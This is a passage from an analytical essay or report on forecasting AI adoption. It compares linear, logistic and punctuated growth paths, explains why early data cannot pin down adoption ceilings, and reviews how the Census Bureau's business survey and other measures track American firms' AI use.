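Solar additions compounded, as adoption does early on an S-curve, so this history is evidence against forecasting equal steps for a young technology, but it is little evidence for the punctuated path. Whether AI counts as young depends on the measure. A straight line may work well for the share of workers who use AI, since an S-curve is nearly straight around its midpoint. It is riskier for depth of use, which is about 6% of work hours and could still be at the stage where solar forecasters went wrong.

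### Why many tasks might cross over at once

The argument for a jump in AI adoption starts with a manager deciding whether to hand over one task. Let H be the cost of having a person do it and c the cost of running an AI agent and reviewing its work. If the agent fails, a person has to do the task after all, and the firm also bears some extra damage D, such as a missed deadline. With a success rate of p, handing the task over pays when

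p > 1 − (H − c) / (H + D)

Suppose H is $100 and c is $20. If failure costs nothing extra, the agent is worth using at any success rate above 20%. That threshold rises to 80% if a failure causes $300 of extra damage, and to 95% if it causes $1,500. For work with $300 of extra damage, improving the success rate from 60% to 75% therefore changes nothing, while improving it from 75% to 85% moves all of the work to the agent.

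The effect is stronger for long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a ten-step task only 35% of the time. The completion rate rises to 74% with 97% accuracy per step and to 90% with 99% accuracy. A small gain on each step can carry the whole task past its threshold. If much office work consists of tasks of similar length and risk, a lot of it could pass the threshold within a few model releases, after a period in which better models seemed to make little difference.

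Agents have improved fast enough for a jump in adoption to be possible. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The same announcement gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so about half of the thirteen-month gain is Fable 5.2's lead over those two models.

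These scores measure what agents can do, not how much clients use them. A score of 41.3% also doesn't mean that clients could safely delegate 41.3% of their projects. Agents might nearly always succeed on some kinds of project and nearly always fail on others, in which case clients can delegate the first group today. Or they might succeed about 41% of the time on every kind, in which case clients can't yet delegate any project that needs 80% reliability. Meanwhile, the share of work hours in which Americans use generative AI has risen by only about two percentage points since late 2024.

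Other technologies have also improved in bursts. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied 29 performance measures, such as memory speed, in catalogues listing 1.74 million electronic components. For each measure, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of each year's products reached, and counted an advance when that level rose at least 26% above its previous record. About 78% of advances lasted a single year. On average, 79% of the improvement over the three years beginning with an advance came in the first year, compared with a third if progress had been steady. Part of this unevenness comes from the method, because the record of a noisy series rises in steps even when the underlying trend is smooth.

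Their other results support the case for a jump in adoption less. In the median category, only 1.46% of listed products performed at least three quarters as well as the frontier. Manufacturers kept selling mostly lower-specification products, presumably because those were good enough for most buyers or because switching was costly. The catalogues list products rather than sales, so they can't show what most buyers chose. When M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to forecast the next advance in 204 capabilities, adding data on competition and the range of products didn't improve their forecasts.

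Finally, AI can help with its own deployment. A coding agent can write the software that connects another agent to a firm's old databases, a job that usually takes specialists months. If each wave of adoption makes the next one cheaper, growth could keep accelerating past the point where an S-curve would slow. Faster progress would also mean that tasks reach their thresholds closer together in time.

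### Why the jumps might average out

Firms have different thresholds. Suppose the success rate they require for a task follows a bell curve, with an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and each firm switches as soon as agents reach its level. If reliability rises 5 points a year, adoption takes about five years to climb from 10% to 90%. Although each firm switches all at once, the result is the ordinary smooth S-curve that comes from differences between adopters.

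This objection weakens as progress speeds up. If reliability rises 20 points a year, the same firms make the same climb in about fifteen months. Firms are also less independent than the example assumes. Many buy from the same few AI developers and receive a new model on the same day, and a court ruling or an insurer's decision could change the threshold for a whole profession at once. Even if the average across firms rises smoothly, the head of a single hospital or call centre still has to plan for one jump whose date she doesn't know.

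Delays after the decision smooth the path further. A firm that wants an agent to handle claims has to buy it, settle who is liable for its mistakes and change the jobs around it, much as factory owners had to rebuild before they benefited from electric motors. If every firm decided to adopt at the start of 2027 and needed between one and four years to finish, with finishing times spread evenly over that range, adoption would stay at zero for a year and then rise in a straight line, by a third of firms a year for three years. *AITG* assumes similar delays in returns, with most costs falling in the first 12 to 18 months of a programme and value arriving over 24 to 42 months.

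AI can shorten only some parts of a deployment. If a deployment takes 18 months, of which 6 are software work, and agents cut the software work by 80%, the project still takes more than 13 months. Contract negotiations and staff consultations take as long as before, unless firms also change how they do them.

Experts have expected long delays of this kind. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report on a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines. The dates deserve little weight, because the median for full automation had been 2164 a year earlier and changes in wording alone can move such answers by 10 to 15 years. But the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers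 see deployment as a separate and slower process.

Weak links limit the gain even where firms do adopt. If AI takes over six hours of a ten-hour process and does them instantly, the process still takes four hours, however much the AI improves. *AITG* builds this limit into its formula for the value a firm captures. A firm that scores 8.0 for automating its processes and 3.5 for the state of its data averages 5.75, but the formula gives about 4.0 when it uses only those two scores, weighted equally. Raising the 8.0 to a perfect 10 barely changes the result, while raising the 3.5 to 5 lifts it to about 5.6.

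The weak-links argument also allows for a large gain late in adoption. While one step still needs a person, the firm has to keep that person, so automating the other steps brings limited savings. Once AI can do the last step too, the firm no longer needs anyone on the process, and most of the change in employment may come then.

These objections apply most strongly to the share of workers who use AI at all. That share has risen steadily since 2024 without a long flat stretch, so a path of stalls and jumps does not describe it well. A jump is easier to imagine in the share of work that firms hand over entirely to agents, where reliability thresholds matter most.

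### Booms that turn into busts

The paths described so far only go up. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a model in which a technology can also collapse. An AI winter is a period, such as the late 1980s, when funding and interest in AI fell sharply. The model links ten related technologies in a network, each connected to five others on average. Demand for each technology grows logistically towards a ceiling, which rises as its neighbours develop. In this part of the model, growth can stall and then resume when a related technology advances, which gives much the same plateaus and rises as successive S-curves.

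They then add supply and investment. Strong demand attracts investment, investment raises supply, and supply uses up the demand. When investment responds weakly and developments spread slowly between technologies, the system overshoots a little and settles. If investment responds strongly enough or developments spread fast enough, demand swings between booms and busts, with later booms generally larger than earlier ones, until it collapses to zero. With investment held at the same level, raising the rate of spread between technologies fivefold turned a stable market into a chaotic one. In the chaotic market, two runs that started with almost identical demand soon diverged, so a forecaster couldn't predict when booms would occur even with the right equations. Having a few highly connected technologies in the network made booms and busts more likely.

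Roman and Bertolotti compare these swings with trading in non-fungible tokens, digital collectibles whose market boomed and crashed within a few years. They chose the parameters to illustrate the model's behaviour, did not calibrate them to AI, and say that a bust is not inevitable. Their key assumption is that supply satisfies demand, which then has to recover. But a firm that has rebuilt its billing around an agent goes on using it every day, so its demand does not run out. The model is therefore more plausible for investment in data centres and AI companies than for the use of tools that people already rely on.

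An investment bust could still slow adoption if it raised prices or delayed better models. In a forecast that divides a ten-year total into annual steps, some steps would then be close to zero, or negative if firms gave up tools they had adopted. Linear and logistic paths can't produce a negative step, so the forecaster would have to add a decline as a separate scenario.

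## Why early data fit several curves

Early in a technology's spread, forecasters can rarely choose among a line, an S-curve and a path with jumps by checking which best fits the adoption figures, because very different curves pass within a percentage point or so of the same few figures. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the available data can determine its value. Early data usually give a rough value for a logistic curve's growth rate k, but barely constrain its ceiling L and its midpoint.

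### Growth far below the ceiling

The slope of a logistic curve depends, as before, on the number of users and the room left below the ceiling:

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

where y is the adoption share and y′ is the speed at which it rises. The bracket works as a brake. At 2% adoption with a ceiling of 80% it equals 0.975, so adoption grows almost as fast as it would with no ceiling. Dividing both sides by y gives the proportional growth rate:

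y′/y = k − (k/L)y

On a logistic curve, the yearly growth rate falls in a straight line as adoption rises, from k when almost nobody has adopted to zero at the ceiling, L. To estimate L, a forecaster in effect extends this line to the point where growth stops, but early data cover only its far left end. If k is 0.4, adoption of 5% grows at 36% a year with a ceiling of 50% and at 38% with a ceiling of 100%. A survey with a margin of error of half a point could easily put the measured growth rate off by 15 points, which hides the 2-point difference. At 25% adoption, the two rates are 20% and 30%. The same survey error then shifts the measured rate by only about 3 points, so the forecaster can tell the ceilings apart.

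A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three error-free readings would be enough to determine it. Suppose surveys a year apart measure adoption at 3.0%, then 4.4%, then one of the figures in the first column below. For each figure, the other columns describe the only logistic curve that passes through all three points.

| Third reading | Ceiling | k | Midpoint (years after first survey) | Adoption after ten years |
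|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 12% | 0.56 | 1.9 | 12% |
| 6.2% | 19% | 0.47 | 3.5 | 18% |
| 6.3% | 30% | 0.44 | 5.0 | 27% |
| 6.4% | 81% | 0.40 | 8.1 | 55% |
| 6.5% | None | – | – | – |

Moving the third reading from 6.2% to 6.4% raises the fitted ceiling from 19% to 81%, while k changes only from 0.47 to 0.40. At 6.5%, percentage growth is rising from one reading to the next, so no logistic curve fits. More surveys would help, but few surveys of firms or workers are accurate to 0.2 percentage points.

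Data from a logistic curve can fit an exponential closely up to the midpoint. Armstrong's *Distinguishing logistic curves* plots a logistic curve up to its midpoint beside the exponential 0.51e^(0.69x), which never levels off. The two are never more than 2% of the ceiling apart, or about 1.5 percentage points if the ceiling is 80%. When the plot stops at a quarter of the ceiling, a different exponential stays within half a percent. Past the midpoint, the logistic curve and the first exponential separate quickly, and by the time the logistic curve reaches 88% of its ceiling, the exponential has passed 200%. The logistic curve has a growth rate, k, of 1, while the matching exponentials grow at 0.69 and 0.85. Someone who mistook the curve for an exponential would therefore underestimate k by 31% with data up to the midpoint, or by 15% with data up to a quarter of the ceiling.

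### A ceiling that leaves no trace

In these examples better data would eventually solve the problem, because a logistic curve begins to slow, very slightly, with its first user. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that other S-curves offer no such help. They replace the bracket with a different brake:

y′ = k × min(1, 2 − 2y/L) × y

The term min(1, 2 − 2y/L) is the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L. When adoption is below half the ceiling L, 2 − 2y/L is more than 1, so the term equals 1 and adoption grows exponentially at rate k. Above half, the term falls towards zero and adoption levels off at L. The result is an S-curve that grows fastest at half its ceiling, as a logistic curve does, but L has no effect on the curve before that point.

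Three such curves that start at 5% with k at 0.4 and have ceilings of 20%, 50% and 90% are identical for the first 21 months, until adoption reaches 10%. Even perfect daily data from that period could not show which curve adoption was following. A forecaster could conclude only that the ceiling is at least twice the latest figure. After ten years the curves stand at 20%, 50% and 88%.

Nobody has shown that technologies follow this equation rather than the logistic one. But the logistic form assumes that the shrinking pool of non-users slows growth from the start, and Young's comparison of contagion, social influence and social learning found that adoption can follow other shapes. For example, a supplier that hires salespeople in proportion to its revenue might grow at a constant rate until customers became hard to find. A forecaster who estimates a ceiling from early data is assuming that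 the logistic form is exactly right in the years when it is hardest to check.

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated a forecaster who keeps refitting an S-curve as data arrive. The estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast until the true midpoint came, so the forecaster would predict every year that growth was about to peak. Anyone who used these fits to divide a ten-year total into annual steps would make the current year's step the largest and later ones smaller, and would have to redo the division the next year.

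### Nearly straight in the middle

A logistic curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, as Levinson's tangents suggest. Between 20% and 80% of the ceiling, the best straight line is off by at most about 1.1% of the ceiling. On BCG's curve, this stretch lasts almost seven years, from mid-2028 to mid-2035, as adoption climbs from 18% to 73% of firms. The line is off by at most one percentage point over those years, so a survey would need to be more accurate than that to show the curve bending.

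Doubling k and halving L leaves the midpoint slope, kL/4, unchanged. In every row of the table below, 30% of workers use the technology today, and that share is rising by 5 points a year.

| Path | Two years ago | One year ago | Today | In one year | In three years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 20.0% | 25.0% | 30% | 35.0% | 45% | 80% |
| Ceiling 90%, k = 0.25 | 20.9% | 25.2% | 30% | 35.2% | 46% | 77% |
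| Ceiling 60%, k = 0.33 | 20.4% | 25.1% | 30% | 34.9% | 44% | 58% |
| Ceiling 40%, k = 0.67 | 17.7% | 24.3% | 30% | 34.2% | 38% | 40% |

The first three paths stay within a point of each other over the two years of history but end 22 points apart. The path with a 40% ceiling misses the oldest reading by about 2 points, which a large survey might detect. So the steady rise since 2024 in the share of American workers who use generative AI doesn't prove that adoption is following a linear path.

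Punctuated paths bring the opposite danger, because a plateau alone doesn't show whether growth has ended or only paused. A logistic curve fitted to growth followed by a plateau, such as the one around month 48 of Barr's three-wave index, will match the data very closely and put the ceiling just above the latest figure.

### What happens when researchers fit curves

Marketing researchers found this problem in real sales data. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) studied the Bass model, which describes adoption using the influence of outside sources (p), imitation of existing users (q) and a ceiling on the number of adopters. Published estimates of the ceiling were often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last date in the data. Researchers are unlikely to have stopped so often just as markets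 filled up, so the estimates probably depended on when the data ended.

They then refitted the model to twelve innovations, adding later observations step by step. When observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%. If that pattern held while adoption went from 20% to 30%, an initial ceiling estimate of 50% would rise to about 61%, and q would fall by more than a third.

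Van den Bulte and Lilien found shifts of about the same size in simulated data that the Bass model itself had generated, so the shifts don't show that the model was wrong for those products. They conclude that the data contain too little information for a model this complex. The bias is larger when the data are noisier, when there are fewer data points, and when the last observation is further from the true ceiling. In conditions typical of marketing, the fit can put the ceiling 20% too low and q 30% too high. More flexible models didn't solve the problem, since their extra parameters made the estimates for six innovations shift more as data arrived.

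When p is zero, q is the logistic growth rate k, so errors of this size can be applied to BCG's curve. Lowering the ceiling by 20% and raising k by 30% would move the midpoint from late 2031 to the start of 2030. Adoption would rise by 19 points between 2026 and 2029 instead of 14, and reach 70% in 2036 instead of 76%. The increases would be too large early in the decade and too small later.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, are more optimistic about early fits. They generated S-curves, added random errors, fitted about 35,000 of them and tabulated how far the estimates strayed. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the ceiling will be within 20% of the truth with 90% confidence. (Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives 95% for the same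 case.) Modis (2024), in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, applied the tables to energy data:

| Series | Share of the curve seen | Error in ceiling | Error in midpoint | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American oil from fracking | 30% | ±30% | ±1.5 years | 95% |
| World energy consumption | 70% | ±14% | ±3 years | 90% |
| American oil from standard wells | 85% | ±2.8% | ±3 months | 95% |

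An error of 30% with only 30% of the curve seen is far smaller than Sandberg and colleagues' results would suggest. The two studies disagree mainly because they make different assumptions. Debecker and Modis fitted logistic curves to data generated from logistic curves, so the data always contained a slight early slowdown. Sandberg and colleagues let the slowdown begin later, which removes that early information. Debecker and Modis's tables therefore give the error for someone who already knows that the process is logistic, which a forecaster choosing between shapes does not know.

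Using the tables early is also circular, because the forecaster has to use the fitted ceiling to estimate how much of the curve the data cover. Suppose adoption is 20% and the fitted ceiling is 40%. The data then seem to cover half the curve, and if they are accurate, the rule of thumb puts the ceiling between 32% and 48%. If the true ceiling is 80%, the data cover only a quarter of the curve, and the range is much too narrow and excludes the true ceiling.

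In Modis's own field, logistic curves have fit long runs of data closely and then stopped fitting. In the 1970s and 1980s Cesare Marchetti described the shares of coal, oil, gas and nuclear power in world energy with a few logistic curves, which matched more than a century of data. The shares then drifted away from the curves. Proponents expected the deviations to fade, but Modis now calls the model "unquestionably no longer valid". American oil production also followed a logistic curve closely until 2008, when the curve was about 80% complete, and then fracking created a second wave.

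### A good fit to the wrong model

Even a forecaster who could identify the year of fastest growth would need to know which S-curve adoption follows to estimate its ceiling. A logistic curve grows fastest at 50% of its ceiling, while a Gompertz curve, another standard choice, grows fastest at about 37%. If growth peaks when adoption is 30%, the logistic ceiling is 60% and the Gompertz ceiling is about 82%.

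Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 models from the literature and sorted them into three classes by when growth peaks. They tested how well a forecaster could select among them using how closely each model fits the data and how stable its estimates are. With simulated data, identifying a class of plausible models was easier than identifying the best one. Goodness of fit is a poor guide because all the serious candidates fit well. In the table of paths above, the paths with 60% and 90% ceilings differ in fit by half a point two years back, but their forecasts differ by 19 points.

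### Remedies and their limits

**Fixing the ceiling from outside evidence** makes the largest difference. In the earlier example, three surveys gave readings of 3.0%, 4.4% and either 6.2% or 6.5%. With the ceiling unknown, changing the last reading from 6.2% to 6.5% changed the forecast from a 19% ceiling to no ceiling. If the forecaster sets the ceiling at 50% and fits a straight line to the log-odds, as Griliches did, the midpoint falls 6.9 years after the first survey with the lower reading and 6.5 years with the higher one.

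The uncertainty now lies in the choice of ceiling. With the 6.2% reading, a ceiling of 30% puts the midpoint about 5 years after the first survey and adoption after ten years at 27%. A ceiling of 80% puts the midpoint at about 8.5 years and adoption after ten years at 52%. Choosing a ceiling is still better than fitting one to three points, because people can check the reasoning behind a ceiling such as Acemoglu and Arnon's 23%.

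Sandberg and colleagues suggest that a known growth rate can also help. In the logistic equation, if adoption y is growing at a rate g, then

L = y / (1 − g/k)

At 5% adoption and 36% growth, a k of 0.40 implies a ceiling of 50%, but a k of 0.42 implies 35%, and 0.38 implies 95%. To estimate the ceiling, the forecaster would have to know k to within a percent or two, and k differs far more than that between one past technology and the next. The internet's k may give a reasonable speed for AI adoption, but it can't be used to work out how far adoption will go.

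*New Models from Old* fits the Bass model using a **prior**, a starting estimate based on past technologies. The simplest way to update a prior with new data is to weight each estimate by one over its squared error. Suppose past technologies suggest an adoption ceiling of 50%, give or take 20 points, and a fit to early AI data gives 80%, give or take 60. The prior then gets nine times the weight of the data, and the combined estimate is 53%. If later data give 80% with an error of 10 points, the data get four times the weight of the prior, and the estimate rises to 74%. This method keeps a forecaster from overreacting to noisy data, but in the early years the forecast is almost entirely the prior. If the past technologies were badly chosen, the forecast will stay wrong until the data are precise enough to settle the ceiling on their own.

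Meade and Islam's results led them to **averaging over models**, which has a good record elsewhere. In *Forecasting*, a review of the field, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) note that the best entries in the M4 Competition, a contest between forecasting methods, combined several methods, and that combining helps most when the methods are diverse, so that their errors differ. Averaging a logistic, a Gompertz and a Bass curve fitted to the same early data combines methods that are not very diverse, because all three are likely to have ceilings that are too low.

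The average also differs in shape from every curve in it. Suppose three logistic paths have a ceiling of 60% and a k of 0.8, with midpoints in 2028, 2031 and 2034. Each climbs from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in 5.5 years and rises by 12 points a year at its steepest. Their average takes 8.5 years to make the same climb and never rises by more than 6.4 points a year. As with equal steps, a planner who used the average to judge the busiest year would prepare for too little change, in this case about half of what each path implies.

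**Reporting a range of midpoints** avoids this, because each path keeps its own steepness. A forecaster can get the range by repeatedly adding random errors of the size seen in the data, refitting the curve each time and plotting all the results. The blog post *Uncertainty when forecasting s-curves* (Jeremy, 2020) works through this and similar methods on simulated data. With real data, the forecaster has to estimate the size of the errors, often by resampling the data. The range covers only survey error. Every refitted curve is still logistic, so none can show a jump, and all of them share any bias toward a low ceiling.

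Modis says fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as possible. To roughly correct for that bias, he runs several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, which usually gives most weight to recent data. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. The correction depends on judgement, as he acknowledges, and someone who wanted a high forecast could use it to get one.

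### Where a fitted curve is still useful

Uncertainty about the ceiling matters little over short horizons. In the table of paths with the same level and slope, all four are within a point of each other after one year, and the three that fit the history best are within 2.5 points after three years. Similarly, the upper error in Modis's forecast of world energy consumption grows from 1.9% in the first year to 7.7% in 2050, even with 70% of the curve already observed. A firm deciding how many software licences to buy next year can use almost any curve that fits. A finance ministry planning three years ahead can do the same if it expects no jump, but it should check how a low ceiling would change the third-year forecast.

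Curves are also reliable for technologies whose growth has clearly slowed, and for describing the past. Griliches's growth rates summarised how fast hybrid corn had spread in Iowa and Georgia, and comparing those rates doesn't require forecasting either state's ceiling.

Any forecast from a fitted curve assumes that the future will bring the same kinds of events as the past. Modis argues that if rivals launched strong products many times during the period the data cover, the curve already accounts for more such launches. By this reasoning, a curve fitted to AI use since 2022 accounts for new models every few months, because they came out that often during those years. It doesn't account for firms handing whole jobs to agents if that hardly happened in the same period.

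## What business surveys of AI use show

A small error in one survey reading can greatly change the ceiling of a fitted adoption curve, even when every survey asks the same question. The Census Bureau has reworded the AI question twice since November 2025 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the main official record of AI use by American firms. In its short history, the survey has shown a temporary fall in AI use and a jump that came mostly from new wording.

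### A new panel every two weeks

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) Data* describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of about 200,000. The bureau surveys one panel every two weeks, so it contacts each business once every 12 weeks for a year. Only about one in ten replies. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports an average of about 20,000 responses per survey in late 2025.

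From September 2023 the bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks, and whether they expected to within six months. Firms could answer yes, no or do not know, and the published rate is the share of all respondents who said yes. The rate for current use rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later.

Some of the movement in the rate is due to chance. For a simple random sample of 20,000, the standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points. The survey isn't a simple random sample, but its 24 results from November 2025 to early October 2026 give a rough check: their scatter around a steady rise implies an error of about 0.4 points each. Estimates for single sectors are noisier. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, puts their standard errors at 1 to 3 points.

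### The fall of summer 2025

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of AI use by firm size, with each point an average of six surveys. The chart showed use among firms with 250 or more employees peaking at about 14% in July and then falling to about 12%. Holmes's *Census Bureau Says Corporate AI Adoption is Slowing* reported that use had fallen across American businesses in recent months. Tom's Hardware's *AI adoption rate is declining among large companies* mentioned analysts' warnings of an "AI winter", and Gizmodo asked whether AI was "a trendy bauble".

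Firms with 250 or more employees make up about 2% of responses, or roughly 440 per survey at the late-2025 response rate. With 13% of them using AI, the standard error is about 1.6 points for one survey and 0.7 for an average of six. A 2-point fall between two such averages is about two standard errors of the difference, a little more or less depending on how many surveys the averages share. That would be fair evidence of a decline if someone had decided beforehand to watch large firms. It is weaker evidence here because people picked out large firms after seeing that their line fell the most of the seven on the chart.

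The share of all firms using AI had risen from 7.4% to 9.2% in the second quarter and reached 10% in September. Growth may still have slowed, as Allen finds a slowdown around the second quarter of 2025 in most of the five large industries he examines, though not in finance. A forecaster could reasonably have concluded that adoption was growing more slowly for a while, but not that firms were giving up AI.

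### A jump made of words

The Census Bureau then changed the question, asking from 17 November 2025 whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions". The bureau's interviews had shown why the old wording undercounted AI use, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. Some respondents skipped the question because they didn't think of their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered no and then described using AI for hiring or accounting.

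The first result under the new wording was 17.3%, compared with 10% in September. At the old series' pace of about 4 points a year, two months of real growth would explain less than one point of the 7-point difference. If the two series are plotted as one line, the change looks just like the jump in a punctuated path.

Multiplying the old series by 1.7 does not correctly join it to the new one, because the multiplier differs by industry. In Allen's figures, measured use rose by 47% in professional services, from about 23% to 33%, and by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%. The multiplier depends on the share of an industry's AI users who work outside production, and that share has probably changed since 2023. Ramp reports that one Census economist opposed the rewording because it cut off the record of growth from 2023 to 2025.

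### What the new series shows

Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census figures, lists every result since the change. An average of six surveys at a time includes each panel once.

| Surveys covering periods that end | Firms using AI, average | Change from previous six |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 – 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | – |
| 8 February – 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | +1.0 |
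| 3 May – 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | +1.9 |
| 26 July – 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | +2.5 |

The steps grew from 1.0 to 2.5 points, and the error on each average is only about 0.2 points, so the growth is far too large to be due to chance. The latest survey result in the table is 24.6%.

Large firms are well ahead of small ones in AI use. Willison (2026) rebuilt the chart from the same source in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, and Apollo's line now looks very different. On six-survey averages, use among firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30% in February to 40.7% in October. It was 33.5% for firms with 100 to 249 employees and between 21% and 24% for every size group below 50. Firms with one to four employees had a higher rate, 23.3%, than those with five to nineteen.

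Growth in AI use among small firms was hard to see at first. In May, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reported a significant increase since December among firms with at least 20 employees, but no significant increase among smaller ones. Fewer than 20% of the smallest firms used AI at the time. The May result did not mean that adoption among small firms had plateaued, since their growth became clear within five months. These firms matter most for the national rate because 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees.

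### "Super Intelligence"

The second rewording came on 19 October 2026. To comply with Executive Order 14434, the bureau now asks firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that the term was formerly AI. It also replaced the old examples, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with everyday uses such as data analysis, marketing and customer service. The unfamiliar name could lower the number of yes answers, while the more recognisable examples could raise it.

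In the first two results, 24.2% and 25.0% of businesses answered yes. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% said they did not know whether they used AI, and that nobody has established a link to the new name. Allen puts the "do not know" share at 10–11% in late 2025. If the new name created about three points of extra "do not know" answers, and those firms use AI as often as the rest, it would have lowered the yes share by nearly a point.

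### Why 18%, 41% and 78% can all be right

Other measures taken within weeks of the November rewording differ by far more than any of these changes. The Real-Time Population Survey asks individuals whether they use generative AI at work. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty asks senior executives about their firms. Allen compares both with BTOS.

| Source, late 2025 | What the percentage counts | Share |
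|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% |
| BTOS, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm used AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

The measured rate of AI adoption can depend heavily on whether a survey counts firms or workers. In a hypothetical economy, one firm has 900 employees, half of whom use AI, and ten firms have 10 employees each and use none. Then 9% of firms and 45% of workers use AI, and 90% of workers have an employer that uses it. Employment in the real economy is nearly as concentrated, with firms of 250 or more employees making up 0.9% of firms and employing 56% of workers.

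Allen thinks the mix of firms in each sample probably explains a considerable share of the gap between BTOS and the executive survey. The employment-weighted BTOS figure in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* suggests a smaller role. Weighting raises the BTOS figure from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 points between it and the executive survey's 78%. Most of the remaining 46 points must come from who answers and how they understand the question. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* likewise attributes most of the differences between firm surveys to measurement.

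Respondents not knowing whether their firm uses AI can't explain much of the difference between surveys. Even if every BTOS firm that answered "do not know" used AI, the unweighted rate would be about 29%. Allen suggests that BTOS respondents may count only substantial use, and that executives may feel pressure to report AI use because it looks efficient.

Surveys of workers also give different answers to similar questions. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in a March 2026 household survey, about 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks. The bureau's survey of firms put AI use at 19% that month. The Real-Time Population Survey, which covers only generative AI, found 39% using it weekly in the second quarter. Naming 11 tasks probably reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget.

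British figures vary in the same way, as the possible starting values for BCG's curve showed. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers the share of staff who use AI, how often they use it and what firms spend on it. These measures are closer to what a productivity forecast needs.

A forecaster can use any of these measures, as long as the starting value, the ceiling and the later check all come from the same one. Starting at 18% on one measure and checking the forecast a year later against 41% on another would wrongly suggest a boom in adoption.

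### What payment records add

Ramp, which supplies firms with payment cards and expense software, counts a customer as an AI adopter if it pays an AI company. By this measure, 46.6% of its customers were adopters in December 2025 and more than half were by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

Ramp's index counts firms that pay for AI subscriptions, so it doesn't depend on how a survey question is worded, and paying shows at least some commitment to AI. But the index misses free tools and AI built into other software, and it counts a firm the same whether it buys one subscription or thousands. It also covers only Ramp's customers, who may not resemble American firms in general. The gap of nearly 30 points between Ramp's index and BTOS in December 2025 therefore doesn't show that BTOS was still undercounting by that much.

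The index is better for dating changes in adoption than for measuring its level. It rose 1.6 points in December 2025, the largest monthly rise since April, which fits Allen's finding that growth slowed during 2025. The index also shows that a curve fitted only to OpenAI's customers would have put the ceiling for AI adoption too low. The share of Ramp customers paying OpenAI fell in two of the three months before December, then reached a record 36.8%. It has since levelled off, while Anthropic's share has grown quickly and total adoption has kept rising.

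### How much firms do with it

Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* draws on the Census Bureau's AI supplement, which covers 15 business functions. Among firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in information technology. In 23% of firms, workers use AI for tasks such as writing, document analysis or searching for information, and 65% of firms limit that use to three tasks or fewer.

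More firms have workers who use AI than have adopted it in a business function. Some employees use it without any formal decision by the firm, and some firms have adopted it in a function where no worker uses it for tasks. A firm whose employees already use AI informally could later approve that use and be counted as an adopter, which would raise the firm-level curve without changing the amount of work done with AI.

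Two thirds of users say AI only helps people with their tasks. Firms that use AI in more functions tend to perform better commercially, but this is a correlation, and successful firms may have more money to experiment. Firms that use it in more functions and invest more in changing their operations are also more likely to report cutting jobs. Use by workers has no significant link to job cuts after controlling for those two factors.

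Few businesses report that AI has changed their headcount, and the share has not grown with adoption. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares the two times the bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their headcount over six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase, 2.6% a decrease and 94.6% no change. Two years later the figures were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%, although the share of firms using AI had grown several times over, partly because the bureau had widened its question about AI use.

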